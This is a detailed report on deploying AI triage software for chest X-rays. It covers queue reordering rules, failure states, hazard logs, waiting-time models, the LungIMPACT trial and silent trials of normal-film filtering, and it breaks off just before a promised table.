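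In the earlier example of 1,000 chest X-rays, 635 were AI-negative and five of those were misses. Radiologists read all 1,000 films under either rule, so the total work is the same and only the deadlines differ. Under the upgrade-only rule, all 635 AI-negative films keep their normal reporting target, say two days. Suppose instead that downgrades are allowed, and that the conditions for them exclude 235 of these films and give the other 400 a target of five days. The department can then leave those 400 for a quiet shift, which helps after a weekend or when a radiologist is ill. If the misses are spread evenly, about three of the five patients with a missed abnormality may wait up to three days longer. Sensible conditions should reduce that number, because they exclude the patients most likely to be ill.

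Those conditions depend on the request form, though, and a patient may have coughed blood even if the form doesn't mention it. A film with missing clinical information should therefore not be downgraded at all, which protects patients but reduces the number of films the rule can move. Someone also has to check the conditions or maintain the software that checks them.

The upgrade-only rule can also delay other patients. In the same example, 270 false alarms may move ahead of them, and the department still has to meet every original deadline with its existing staff. It should not expect the software to free up the time needed. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, 56% of radiology departments report that AI has had no effect on workload and 37% report an increase, so at most 7% report a decrease.

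Nobody appears to have directly compared the upgrade-only rule with a conditional downgrade. For a department that reports within a few days, the upgrade-only rule is the better choice, since a downgrade would add a little flexibility at some risk to patients. The case for a conditional downgrade is stronger where films wait for weeks, because the reading time it frees may go to someone with an urgent finding. The Singapore polyclinic's next-day deadline for AI-negative films is one way to limit the risk. A hospital should adopt a downgrade rule only after testing it on its own cases, with a maximum waiting time, and where the law and the product's intended purpose allow it. Such a rule has little professional support. The Royal College of Radiologists published a hypothetical case about AI triage in 2026, but added that the case did not imply acceptance of delayed reporting or of prioritisation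 "based solely on AI outputs".

### When there is no valid result

Some worklists leave unflagged films blank, as with Lunit's triage product, so a film that the software never received looks the same as an AI-negative one. A missing result must never count as a negative result, so the worklist needs at least four states: AI-positive, AI-negative, still processing, and no valid result. The American College of Radiology encourages manufacturers to supply the status of each output and the reason for any rejection, such as poor image quality or an unsupported format. A hospital can make both a condition of purchase.

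| Situation | How to detect it | What happens to the examination |
|---|---|---|
| No output | A timer runs out, for example 15 minutes after the exposure | It keeps its urgency and appears on a list of exceptions |
| Failed or partial transfer | The number of images sent differs from the number received | It keeps its urgency; IT staff resend the images |
| Poor image quality | The software rejects the image, or the radiographer marks it unsuitable | The radiographer decides whether to repeat it; any result from the poor image is void |
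| Wrong body part or view | The header or the radiographer's check shows a mismatch | Any result is void; staff correct the label and a human reads the image as usual |
| Out-of-scope patient | The routing rules find an excluded age, source or condition | The software gets no image; a human reads it as usual, or first if delay is dangerous |
| Unapproved version or suspended software | The version in the output differs from the protocol, or the owner has suspended use | All results are void; the worklist returns to its order before the software |

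Software cannot reliably detect every unsuitable image. It may return a confident negative result for a film that is blurred or cuts off the top of a lung. The radiographer therefore needs a way to void a result even when the software has not rejected the image.

Keeping an unanalysed image at its original urgency is usually enough, but not for emergencies. In the Royal College of Radiologists' hypothetical case, a hospital uses software to move abnormal head CT scans to the top of the list. A child with bleeding inside the skull has a scan, which the software does not prioritise because it is not approved for children. The radiographer notices the abnormality but says nothing, assuming the software will flag it, and the report comes several hours late. The child's scan keeps its original urgency, but adults' flagged scans move ahead of it. The hospital responds by putting every child's head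 CT at the top of the list, whatever it shows, which is practical where there are few such scans. The case also supports a clause requiring staff to report what they notice exactly as they did before the software was introduced.

### Building the hazard log

A hazard log records what could go wrong, how serious it would be and what the hospital has done about it. Its vocabulary comes from ISO 14971 (current edition 2019), the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous situation exposes people to a hazard, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. An AI-negative result on a film with a tumour causes harm only through a further step, such as a late reading or a cancelled referral. The hospital can often block that step even though it cannot improve the software.

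ISO 14971 also ranks risk controls, with safe design first, then protective measures, then information and training. A worklist that cannot move a film down the queue is therefore a better control than an alarm that sounds when a film is moved down, and both are better than an email asking staff to be careful.

ISO 14971 is mainly for manufacturers, but two NHS standards apply similar methods to health IT in England: DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy their products. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* gives the current versions as 4.2 and 3.2 respectively, both from 2018. The manufacturer analyses its product first, and any health organisation considering the product can ask for the documents, as NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains. The hospital then adds the hazards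 from its own queue rules, staff and referral pathways, which the manufacturer cannot know. The NHS advises against adopting technology that does not meet the standards.

NHS bodies must currently "have regard to" the two standards, a weaker duty than compliance. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to bind both health organisations and IT suppliers, and a consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026. NHS England's 2025 focus groups identified AI governance as a gap, so a hospital that follows the current standards closely could still overlook automation bias or drift. It should add both risks to the log. The Royal College of Radiologists already advises departments to plan for false negatives and record the plan in their DCB0160 documents.

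Each entry needs a cause, an effect, a severity, a likelihood, the controls and the evidence that the controls work. DCB0160 users commonly score severity and likelihood on a matrix. This one comes from the safety case for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
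| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Risk scores of 4 and 5 are unacceptable. A score of 3 is acceptable only when reducing the risk further is impractical, 2 is tolerable if the cost of reducing it further would outweigh the benefit, and 1 needs no action. The death of one patient is rated "major" and the deaths of several "catastrophic". A fault that marked every unanalysed film as negative could harm many people before anyone noticed, so it counts as catastrophic and scores 3 even if its likelihood is very low.

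The likelihood scale is vaguer. "Medium" is defined only as "possible", without specifying whether that is per patient or per year. An error that affects one film in 10,000 is very unlikely for any one patient but likely to happen several times a year in a large department. Each likelihood rating in the log should be labelled as per patient or per year. A yearly figure for the department is usually more informative, because the hospital is deciding whether to run the software for everyone.

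### A worked example: coughing of blood and an AI-negative film

A 58-year-old former smoker tells her GP that she has been coughing blood, and the GP can find no explanation. The GP makes an urgent suspected cancer referral and requests an urgent chest X-ray, which the AI software classifies as normal. NICE's *Recommendations organised by site of cancer* gives two separate grounds for such a referral: chest X-ray findings that suggest lung cancer, or unexplained coughing of blood at the age of 40 or over. She qualifies on the second ground alone, so she still qualifies whether the software or a radiologist has called the X-ray normal.

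| Software result | Human report | What happens to the film | What happens to the referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No valid result | Not yet | Stays urgent | Continues |
| AI-negative | Not yet | Stays urgent | Continues |
| AI-positive | Not yet | Stays urgent, or rises if the protocol gives the finding a higher level | Continues |
| AI-negative | Normal | Reading complete | Continues, because the symptom is sufficient |
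| AI-negative | Suspicious | The human report stands; the department records the disagreement | Continues, with the finding added |
| AI-positive | Normal | Second look under the escalation procedure | Continues |

Her film stays in the second row until a radiologist reads it. The software may not stop the referral under any row, but a clinician who learns something new about the patient can still change the plan.

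For the hazard log, the department needs to estimate how often patients like her could come to harm. In LungIMPACT, 55 people with lung cancer had X-rays that were AI-negative, out of 93,326 X-rays in total. At that rate, a department that reports 20,000 similar X-rays a year would expect about 12 such patients. If one in five of them had coughed blood, two or three would resemble this case. Not every delay would change the outcome, so "medium" is a defensible likelihood for serious harm before any controls.

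| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | AI-negative result for a patient who coughs blood and has lung cancer |
| Cause | The tumour is invisible on the film or scores below the threshold; a queue rule or a member of staff then treats the result as a reason to wait |
| Effect | Late report or cancelled referral, and late diagnosis |
| Severity | Major: possible death of one patient |
| Likelihood before controls | Medium, per year for the whole department |
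| Score before controls | 3 |
| Controls | The worklist cannot lower the requested urgency; coughing of blood on the request form sets the level to urgent; only a clinician can close the referral; training covers false negatives |
| Evidence | Test requests with AI-negative results stay urgent in the worklist; a monthly check finds no referral closed on the software's result |
| Score after controls | 3 (low likelihood) until the tests pass, then 2 (very low) |
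| Owner and review | Named radiologist; yearly, and after any change of software, scanner or request form |

The first score of 3 isn't acceptable as it stands, because an upgrade-only setting is a practical way to reduce the risk. The score stays at 3 until someone has tested the setting, since a worklist may not behave as its configuration screen suggests. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requirements for suppliers call for a log that traces each hazard from detection to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. A hospital that keeps its own log to the same standard can later find out which controls were in force on the day a patient's film was read.

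## Reordering the reading queue without leaving missed cases behind

An upgrade-only rule prevents software from lowering a film's urgency level, but the film can still move back in the queue when others are upgraded. US rules require triage software to leave every case on the list, yet a film on which the software missed disease can still wait much longer to be read. The added wait depends mainly on how busy the readers are and how many films move ahead, and a department can estimate both before it turns on reordering.

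### How long a missed case waits

Take one radiologist who always finishes a film before starting the next. Films arrive at random, and reading times follow an exponential distribution, which means many short reads and a few long ones. Three quantities then determine the average wait before reading starts:

- *r*, the utilisation, is the share of the radiologist's time that all the films together take up;
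- *r*₁ is the part of *r* that AI-positive films take up;
- *W*₀ is the mean time left on the read in progress when a new film arrives, counted as zero if the radiologist is free.

Standard queueing theory gives the waits:

- in order of arrival: *W*₀ ÷ (1 − *r*);
- for AI-positive films read first: *W*₀ ÷ (1 − *r*₁);
- for AI-negative films read after them: *W*₀ ÷ [(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*)].

An AI-positive film waits only for the read in progress and for other AI-positive films, so its wait depends on *r*₁ alone. An AI-negative film waits for everything already on the list and for each AI-positive film that arrives before it is read. Those later arrivals multiply its wait by 1 ÷ (1 − *r*₁).

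Suppose a read takes 10 minutes on average and *r* is 0.9. A read is in progress 90% of the time and, if reading times are exponentially distributed, has an average of 10 minutes left, so *W*₀ is 9 minutes. If films are read in order of arrival, the average wait is 90 minutes. If the software flags 20% of films, *r*₁ is 0.18, and the average waits are about 11 minutes for AI-positive films and 110 for AI-negative ones. If it flags 80%, they rise to about 32 and 321 minutes. Software flagged 80% of cases in one NHS silent trial, a test on live cases in which staff record the output but do not act on it.

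The table repeats the calculation for a quieter and a busier radiologist. Waits are in minutes, and the last column assumes a sensitivity of 90%.

| Utilisation | Share AI-positive | Order of arrival | AI-positive | AI-negative, including missed disease | Average patient with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 10 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| 50% | 80% | 10 | 8 | 17 | 9 |
| 90% | 20% | 90 | 11 | 110 | 21 |
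| 90% | 80% | 90 | 32 | 321 | 61 |
| 95% | 20% | 190 | 12 | 235 | 34 |
| 95% | 80% | 190 | 40 | 792 | 115 |

Reordering the queue does not give the radiologist more reading time. When the radiologist is busy 90% of the time and the AI flags 20% of films, the average wait across all films is still 90 minutes, so any time saved for AI-positive films is added to the waits of AI-negative films. An AI-negative film waits 1 to 7 minutes longer if the radiologist is free half the time, but the added wait can run to hours if the list hardly ever empties.

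The average wait for patients with disease hides the longer wait of those the software misses. At 90% utilisation and 20% flagged, the average falls from 90 minutes to 21, because nine in ten of these patients wait 11 minutes, but the one the software misses waits 110. With 80% flagged, the average still falls, to 61 minutes, while the missed patient waits nearly four hours longer than the original 90 minutes. If all films take equally long to read, the average improves whenever the software's sensitivity is higher than the share of all films flagged, which is true of any software that does better than chance. A shorter average wait for patients with disease is therefore weak evidence that a queue rule is safe.

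The model is much simpler than a real reading queue, where films arrive in bursts, several people read them, and some films carry an urgent request that takes priority over the software's ranking. Abnormal films may also take longer to read than normal ones. If every read took exactly 10 minutes, all the waits would halve, but their ratios would stay the same. The formulas also give average waits, while the patients at most risk are those who wait far longer than average.

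The formulas hold only if *r* is below 1. In a department that receives films faster than it can read them, AI-positive films may still get prompt reports while the AI-negative list grows until someone adds readers or stops the reordering. Such departments have the most to gain from finding urgent films early, but an AI-negative film there could wait indefinitely.

### Choosing which findings move a film up

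A department can control the share of X-rays that are prioritised by choosing which findings trigger priority. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, describe how seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester made that choice for software that detects 124 findings. They ran the software on 1,282 earlier X-rays from people with lung cancer, and silently on 13,802 consecutive X-rays requested by GPs, then compared how often each finding appeared in the two groups.

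They then tested three lists. The shortest contained 18 findings that were at least five times as common in the cancer group. The longest contained all 41 findings that the supplier and clinical leads had classed as potentially worth prioritising. A panel of radiologists, reporting radiographers and chest physicians chose the third list, of 32 findings. In the table, the first three columns of figures come from the study, which assumed that 138 of the 13,802 people had a visible cancer. The waits come from the formulas above, with utilisation at 90%.

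| List | Films flagged | Sensitivity | Cancers missed, of 138 | Wait if missed (minutes) | Average wait with cancer (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 findings | 10.8% | 90.8% | 13 | 100 | 18 |
| 32 findings | 21.6% | 95.9% | 6 | 112 | 15 |
| 41 findings | 37.9% | 97.3% | 4 | 137 | 17 |

The longest list misses the fewest cancers, but its false alarms delay everyone, including the patients it still misses. The panel's list gives the shortest average wait. Going from 32 findings to 41 would mean two fewer people are missed, but the other four would wait about 25 minutes longer. Which list is better depends on how much harm the extra delay does, and 25 minutes does no harm in lung cancer. The choice would matter more in a department where the same proportional delay meant days instead of minutes.

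The software's sensitivity would probably be lower in ordinary use than these figures. Bramley and colleagues included only cancers for which the original report had described an abnormality that needed follow-up. They left out cancers that the reader had missed or that did not show on the film, reasoning that earlier reading would not have changed those patients' care. A second reader might see some of the missed cancers, and the software may miss them too.

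### An FDA model of time saved

*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) presents a more detailed model developed at the FDA. It allows for two radiologists, emergencies that take priority over all other cases, and different reading times for normal and abnormal images. It also assumes that a radiologist interrupts a read as soon as an AI-positive image arrives and resumes it afterwards.

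In Thompson and colleagues' main example, one radiologist is busy 80% of the time, reads take 10 minutes and 10% of patients have the disease. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 88%, the software saves the average patient with the disease about 36 of the 40 minutes they would wait if cases were read in order of arrival. If the radiologist finishes each film before turning to a flagged case, the simpler formulas put the saving at about 29 minutes. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that some radiologists prefer to finish, but they assume interruption because many triage products work that way.

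In their model, the time saved also depends on the software's operating point. If the software flags no cases or every case, the list stays in order of arrival and no time is saved. Between those extremes, the saving grows as the software catches more disease, then shrinks as more false alarms move to the front of the list. The saving is larger with one radiologist than with two, and larger in a busy department than in a quiet one.

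Thompson and colleagues propose measuring the change in the average wait of patients with disease. This average weights the wait of missed patients by 1 − sensitivity, which is only 5% in the example, so a long delay for them hardly changes the result. Under the same assumptions, a missed patient would wait about 50 minutes instead of 40. That is tolerable for many conditions, but the software has also missed these patients' disease. Their model also covers only one disease, and they leave to later work the case of a patient with a different urgent condition that the software does not look for. A hospital that uses their measure should therefore also report the wait of missed patients separately.

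### The Hamburg simulation and a maximum waiting time

Baltruschat and colleagues based their simulation on the arrival and reporting times of 1,408 examinations from two separate weeks. A radiologist also labelled 600 films to establish how common each finding was. The team simulated 11,000 days, or about a million films, with one virtual radiologist who cleared the list once every 24 hours. The software looked for eight findings, which two radiologists had ranked by urgency, with pneumothorax first and a mass seventh.

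The simulation compared reading films in order of arrival with four ways of reordering them. The first used a threshold with few false alarms, and the second used a threshold with few misses. The third added a maximum waiting time to the first, after which any film went to the front. The fourth assumed software that made no mistakes. The table gives the average and longest times to a report, in minutes.

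| Rule | Pneumothorax: average / longest | Mass: average / longest | Normal film: average / longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 / 890 | 81 / 902 | 80 / 940 |
| Reordering, few false alarms | 36 / 1,178 | 64 / 1,556 | 114 / 2,093 |
| Reordering, few misses | 37 / 1,293 | 71 / 1,729 | 102 / 2,094 |
| Reordering with a maximum waiting time | 39 / 979 | 63 / 1,320 | 114 / 1,412 |
| Reordering by perfect software | 30 / 320 | 53 / 1,301 | 132 / 2,087 |

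A more sensitive threshold cut the share of missed pneumothoraces from 18% to 5%, but the longest wait for a pneumothorax rose from 1,178 to 1,293 minutes. The threshold also flagged 20% of films without a pneumothorax, up from 5%, and its false-positive rates for some other findings were far higher, so each patient it still missed could end up behind more films.

The maximum waiting time worked better. It lengthened the average wait for a pneumothorax by about 3 minutes and shortened the longest by more than three hours. The longest wait was still 979 minutes, compared with 890 when films were read in order of arrival, so Baltruschat and colleagues are slightly too generous in describing this as a return to the current standard. For a mass, the longest wait was seven hours longer than in order of arrival. Even with perfect software, one patient with a mass waited 1,301 minutes because films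 with more urgent findings went first. A department that uses triage to find cancer needs to check where cancer ranks as well as how often the software detects it.

The longest wait is also an unstable measure, since it describes one film in a million. The 95th and 99th percentiles, the times within which 95% and 99% of films get a report, would be more stable. Because the virtual radiologist cleared the list every day, the simulation could not produce the backlogs of days or weeks that some hospitals have. Results from one hospital also may not transfer to another. *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs* reported a 2021 simulation in which moving likely abnormal films forward cut their average time to a report by 8% to 29%, depending on the set of films.

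If the maximum waiting time is too short, most films reach it and the list returns to order of arrival. The maximum should fall short of the reporting target by enough time to read the film. With a 48-hour target, for example, a film might move to the front after 36 hours, so that the remaining 12 cover a night. The clock should start when the radiographer takes the image. If it started when the software returned its result, the limit would never apply to films that don't reach the software. If more than a few films reach the limit each week, the department is short of reading time, which a different sorting rule will not fix.

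### Other ways to protect AI-negative films

Several other controls can limit the delay. There is little evidence from radiology on how they compare, so the figures here are calculated from the earlier example, in which about 5.4 films arrive each hour and reads take 10 minutes.

**Ageing of priority.** A film's priority can rise steadily as it waits. The simplest way is to sort the list by arrival time but treat each AI-positive film as if it had arrived, say, four hours earlier. Only AI-positive films that arrive within the next four hours can then move ahead of an AI-negative film. This protects AI-negative films most when the list is long. Suppose an AI-negative film has ten hours of reading ahead of it and the software flags 80% of films. It waits about 36 hours if every AI-positive film goes first, but about 13 hours with the four-hour head start. The head start can also vary by finding,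 with many hours for a suspected pneumothorax and one or none for an enlarged heart.

**Reserved reading slots.** The worklist can reserve a fixed share of reads for the oldest AI-negative film, however many AI-positive films are waiting. If the AI flags 80% of films, about 1.1 AI-negative films arrive each hour. A radiologist who reads six films an hour and takes every fifth from the AI-negative list reads 1.2 AI-negative films an hour, just enough to keep up. Reserved slots guarantee some progress on AI-negative films even when the department cannot keep up with AI-positive ones, but some urgent films wait one read longer. A department can also roster one person to read strictly in order of arrival, which needs no change to the worklist software.

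**Alerts at the time limit.** An alert can warn a named person that a film is about to miss its reporting target. It works only if that person can find someone to read the film. Alerts are still worth adding to the other controls because they can reveal that a sorting rule has failed. One regular list of overdue films is easier to act on than a separate message for each.

If the software sends alerts without reordering the queue, a film with a finding it missed keeps its place unless radiologists break off to read the films in the alerts. If they open every alert immediately, the delay is about the same as with automatic reordering, so a department should limit alerts to findings that need action within minutes or hours.

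Notification is probably enough for a list that clears several times a day. Where films wait for a day or more, automatic reordering should always come with a maximum waiting time, and ageing or reserved slots are worth adding if the software flags a large share of films. Before choosing, the department can simulate each rule on a few weeks of its own arrival and reporting times, as Baltruschat and colleagues did, using the software's results from a silent trial. The simulation should measure how long films wait when the software has missed disease in them. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends that, once triage is in use, departments track the effects of reordering on non-flagged cases and the burden of interruptions, as well as the time to a report for critical findings.

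### Turnaround times in working departments

Automatic reordering appears to speed up reports much more than notification does. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review by Momin and colleagues of 38 studies of triage software. Active reordering cut the time to a report by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for notification alone. The difference is plausible, since an alert has no effect if the radiologist ignores it. But hospitals that installed reordering may have differed from those that chose alerts, and the percentages do not show how long AI-negative cases waited. Reordering alone can't shorten the average wait across the list, so a large gain for AI-positive cases usually means a loss for the others.

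In the Singapore study by Sridharan and colleagues, reports came faster for every group of films, but the new reading order did not cause the gain for normal films. The median time to a report fell from 563 minutes to 19 for critical films and from 672 to 64 for normal ones. The gain for normal films came from the report-drafting tool, which cut the time radiologists spent on each film, and from other changes between the two sessions.

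Sridharan and colleagues also started the clock when a reading session began, and they caution against treating the times as patients' waits. The radiologists read from the live worklist in the first session and from a stored set of the same films in the second. Only 28 films were critical, too few for a precise estimate. The list did work as intended, since critical films came about 45 minutes ahead of normal ones in the second session. But we cannot tell from the results what happened to missed cases, because the study grouped films by the software's triage class, so a pneumothorax that the software missed would count among the normal films.

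### LungIMPACT

LungIMPACT provides much better evidence because it assigned prioritisation at random and followed patients to diagnosis. Between July 2023 and December 2024, each of the five trusts randomly assigned weekdays to prioritisation or ordinary reading. The trial tested the effect of earlier reading rather than the use of AI as such, because the software analysed every film on both kinds of day and the reader could see its marks when reporting. On prioritisation days, the software also immediately notified the worklist of each AI-positive film so that someone could report it at once.

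The median time to a report fell from 47 hours on ordinary days to 34 on prioritisation days. The fastest quarter of reports came within 15.8 hours on ordinary days and 6.6 on prioritisation days, while the slowest quarter took more than 99 and 93 hours. Films near the front of the queue therefore gained most, and those near the back gained little. These figures combine AI-positive and AI-negative films. Woznitza and colleagues do not report separate waits for AI-negative films, so it is unclear whether some of them waited longer.

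None of the later steps became reliably faster:

| Outcome | Ordinary days | Prioritisation days |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to any later CT | 53 days | 53 days |
| Median time to CT, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| CT on the same day as the X-ray | 84 scans | 88 scans |
| CT within 72 hours | 236 scans | 241 scans |
| Median time to urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| Median time to diagnosis of lung cancer | 46 days | 44 days |
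| Median time to start of treatment | 73 days | 76 days |

The stage of cancer at diagnosis did not differ significantly either. The first row includes CT scans done for unrelated reasons, so its median is longer than the time to diagnosis. The second row, which shows no difference, is the better test.

England's lung cancer pathway calls for CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. In a trial with more than 93,000 X-rays, only 477 scans met the 72-hour limit. Saving 13 hours on a report makes little difference to a patient who then waits eight days for a scan. In *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, a statement from University College London Hospitals, which led the trial, Woznitza said, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." He listed telling the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic slot and the specialists'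 meeting.

Woznitza and colleagues conclude that chest X-ray AI "should not include worklist prioritization in this context". They argue that prioritization adds cost and complexity without helping patients, and that the finding probably applies to other products and to other places that already report fairly quickly. They suggest that an AI-positive result should instead prompt an immediate human review, followed by a set of further tests if the reviewer confirms the abnormality.

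One objection is that the trial did not give prioritisation a fair chance. According to the trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), patients on prioritisation days might wait in the department while the software and a radiographer checked the film, and might have CT the same day if possible. But same-day CT was rare with or without prioritisation. Woznitza and colleagues considered requiring an immediate review before the patient left but decided against it, because any benefit might then have come from the new pathway rather than the software. That was reasonable for a trial of prioritisation, but it means the result does not rule out a benefit from combining the software with faster scanning.

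The result is less certain for small effects. The estimated time to diagnosis was 2% shorter with prioritisation, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, or roughly a week either way. The investigators planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 days, so it gives good evidence against a large benefit. The figures for CT make a moderate benefit unlikely.

In LungIMPACT, reporting films 13 hours earlier did not bring forward a lung cancer diagnosis, which takes six weeks, so reporting them 13 hours later probably would not delay it much either. But the trial can't confirm this for patients whom the software missed, because only 55 of the 558 people with lung cancer had AI-negative films. The argument also doesn't apply to a pneumothorax or a serious infection on the same list, where hours can matter.

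The evidence for reordering is more favourable in emergencies, where treatment can start within minutes of a result. Chendeb El Rai and colleagues cite a study of software for blocked brain arteries in which specialists heard about the scan 22 minutes sooner than under standard care and clot removal began 23 minutes sooner after arrival, so the full time saved on the alert carried through to treatment. For outpatient chest X-rays in a hospital like those in LungIMPACT, the expected benefit of reordering is close to zero, so even a small added delay for missed cases is hard to justify. Such a hospital would do better to keep the existing order and focus on earlier CT.

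## Testing normal-case triage before any case goes unread

Reordering a worklist doesn't reduce the number of films radiologists have to read. Closing AI-negative films unread would, which appeals to departments with a backlog, but it would also remove the person most likely to notice what the software missed. A department can estimate how many misses would result, without changing anyone's care, by running a silent trial and comparing the software's results with the radiologists' reports. A UK hospital cannot legally close cases based on such a trial, but it can use the same figures to help judge whether AI-negative films can safely wait.

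### Deciding what counts as a miss

The team should first write down what it wants the software to do, because that determines which errors matter. If films the software marks as normal will be read the next day, a missed pneumothorax is serious but a missed 8 mm nodule is not. The nodule also matters if nobody will ever read those films.

The team also has to define "normal". Nash and colleagues point out that radiologists have no agreed definition, and that a film may be normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease but not for a healthy young adult. Lunit trained one filter to treat any finding as abnormal, including medical devices, bad positioning and poor image quality, according to AuntMinnie's *Can ‘normal filtering’ AI save radiologists time?* A definition this strict lets the filter remove fewer films but makes an AI-negative result easier to interpret.

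For the severity of a miss, a Danish study from 2024 offers a workable scale, which RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes. A chest radiologist graded each missed finding by the response it called for:

- clinically insignificant, if it belonged in the report but needed no action;
- clinically significant, if it needed action;
- critical, if the radiologist would have phoned the referrer, checked whether the clinician already knew, or explicitly recommended follow-up imaging.

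A local protocol should add examples of borderline findings, such as a healed rib fracture or a small nodule in a non-smoker. The team should decide which of these count as significant before it sees any results, because it is tempting to call a miss insignificant when the trial is otherwise going well.

### Running the trial

The software's version and threshold stay fixed throughout, and it analyses every eligible film in sequence. The team counts films without a valid result separately. Radiologists must not see the output, because a report influenced by the software is not an independent check on it. A trust can therefore run a clean silent trial of a product only before its radiologists start seeing the results. This makes timing important in England, where the government plans to give every NHS trust chest X-ray software by 2029 as a "second pair of eyes" for radiologists, according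 to *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*.

Afterwards, the team sorts the radiologists' reports into normal and abnormal. With tens of thousands of reports, it will probably use natural language processing (NLP), software that classifies text. Expert reviewers then look at each AI-negative film with an abnormal report. Ideally, two reviewers judge each film separately, a third settles disagreements, and none of them knows whether the abnormal result came from the software or the report.

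### Thirty-one misses at five NHS sites

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-month trial of this kind at five NHS hospital sites. The product, Annalise CXR Enterprise, analysed 63,083 adult chest X-rays and classified 80% as abnormal and 20% as normal. Compared with the radiologists' reports, it had a sensitivity of 97%, a specificity of 35% and a negative predictive value of 94%.

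An NPV of 94% implies that about 750 of the AI-negative films had reports that the NLP tool labelled abnormal. Most of those disagreements turned out to be unimportant:

| Group | Films |
|---|---|
| All examinations | 63,083 |
| AI-negative | 12,422 |
| AI-negative with a report labelled abnormal | about 750 |
| — labelling errors by the NLP tool | 412 |
| — real disagreements without clinical significance | about 300 |
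| — clinically significant misses | 31 |

The two approximate figures follow from the published percentages. Most of the findings that the software missed were subtle or overlapped other structures.

Storey and colleagues estimate the rate of clinically significant misses at 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 examinations. But radiologists would still have read the 50,661 AI-positive films, so those patients were not at risk from an unread normal result. The miss rate among AI-negative cases is 31 ÷ 12,422, or 0.25%, about 1 in 400. Because there were so few misses, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 1 in 590 to 1 in 280.

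The all-examination figure can also change while the risk to patients with AI-negative films stays the same. If the sites had analysed another 63,083 films and the software had flagged every one, the 0.05% would have halved. The figure is still useful for planning. A department that takes 100,000 similar films a year and closes the AI-negative ones could expect about 50 clinically significant misses.

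### What a comparison with reports cannot find

The NLP tool, not the triage software or the radiologists, made the 412 labelling errors. Such a tool might, for example, label a report abnormal because it mentions a pneumonia that has cleared. The errors lowered the triage software's measured NPV, which would have been about 97% without them.

An NLP tool can also make the opposite mistake and label an abnormal report normal. If the film is AI-negative, the two results then appear to agree and no expert looks at it. AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays* describes a test of four such tools, which labelled between 82.9% and 94.3% of reports correctly and did poorly for patients over 80. In Storey's trial, about 11,700 films appeared normal based on both the software's result and the radiologist's report. If the NLP tool had mislabelled 0.5% of those reports, experts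 would never have seen about 58 real disagreements. About five of these would have been clinically significant, based on the rate of significant misses among the disagreements experts did review (roughly 1 in 11). A local team can check for this by reading a random sample of the reports labelled normal.

Disease is harder to find when both the software and the radiologist miss it, because the report is normal too. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* shows the film of a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness. Both the software and the clinical report classified it as normal, but CT five hours later showed pneumonia. Comparing the software's results with reports would have counted this film as a success. In LungIMPACT, 55 people with lung cancer had AI-negative films. The same comparison would have identified the 22 with abnormal reports and missed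 the other 33.

The 31 misses are still a fair estimate of what patients would lose if nobody read their films, because a radiologist who called the film normal would not have caught the disease either. But the chance that an AI-negative film conceals important disease is higher than 1 in 400 by an unknown amount, so a department should not quote that figure to patients or GPs as the whole risk. To estimate the rest, the department can ask a chest radiologist to reread a random sample of films that the AI and the radiologist both called normal, and it can check for CT findings and cancer diagnoses over the following year.

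### Choosing the operating point

In two older Danish studies, chest radiologists reread every film without seeing the software's output, rather than relying on reports. Both studies used films from January 2020, so their figures are not a guide to current products, but they show what a department gives up when it changes the threshold.

Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), tested ChestLink, which later studies also evaluated for autonomous reporting. They used 1,529 films from four hospitals, 72% of them abnormal. The software missed 10 of 1,100 abnormal films and 1 of 617 with critical findings. It correctly passed 120 films as normal, which was 28% of the normal films but only 7.8% of the total. Of the 130 films it passed altogether, 7.7% had an abnormality and 0.8% had a critical finding. The 0.8% comes from a single patient, and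 the true rate could be as high as 4%.

Plesner and colleagues rejected the comparison that makes the software look much better than radiologists, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. The clinical reports had a sensitivity of only 72% for abnormal films and 93.5% for critical ones, but the radiologists called 91.8% of normal films normal, compared with the software's 28%. They could have missed fewer abnormalities by raising many more false alarms. Almost two-thirds of their apparent misses were unremarkable findings that these hospitals do not routinely report.

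In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), the same group adapted another commercial product to give each film a single score and tested it on 1,961 films. Of these, 730 were "unremarkable", meaning normal or with only minor, predefined findings. *AI Off-Label Tool Can Correctly Exclude Pathology in Chest Radiographs* (Gotkine, 2024) gives the share of unremarkable films that the software could remove at three sensitivities. The remaining columns are calculated from those figures.

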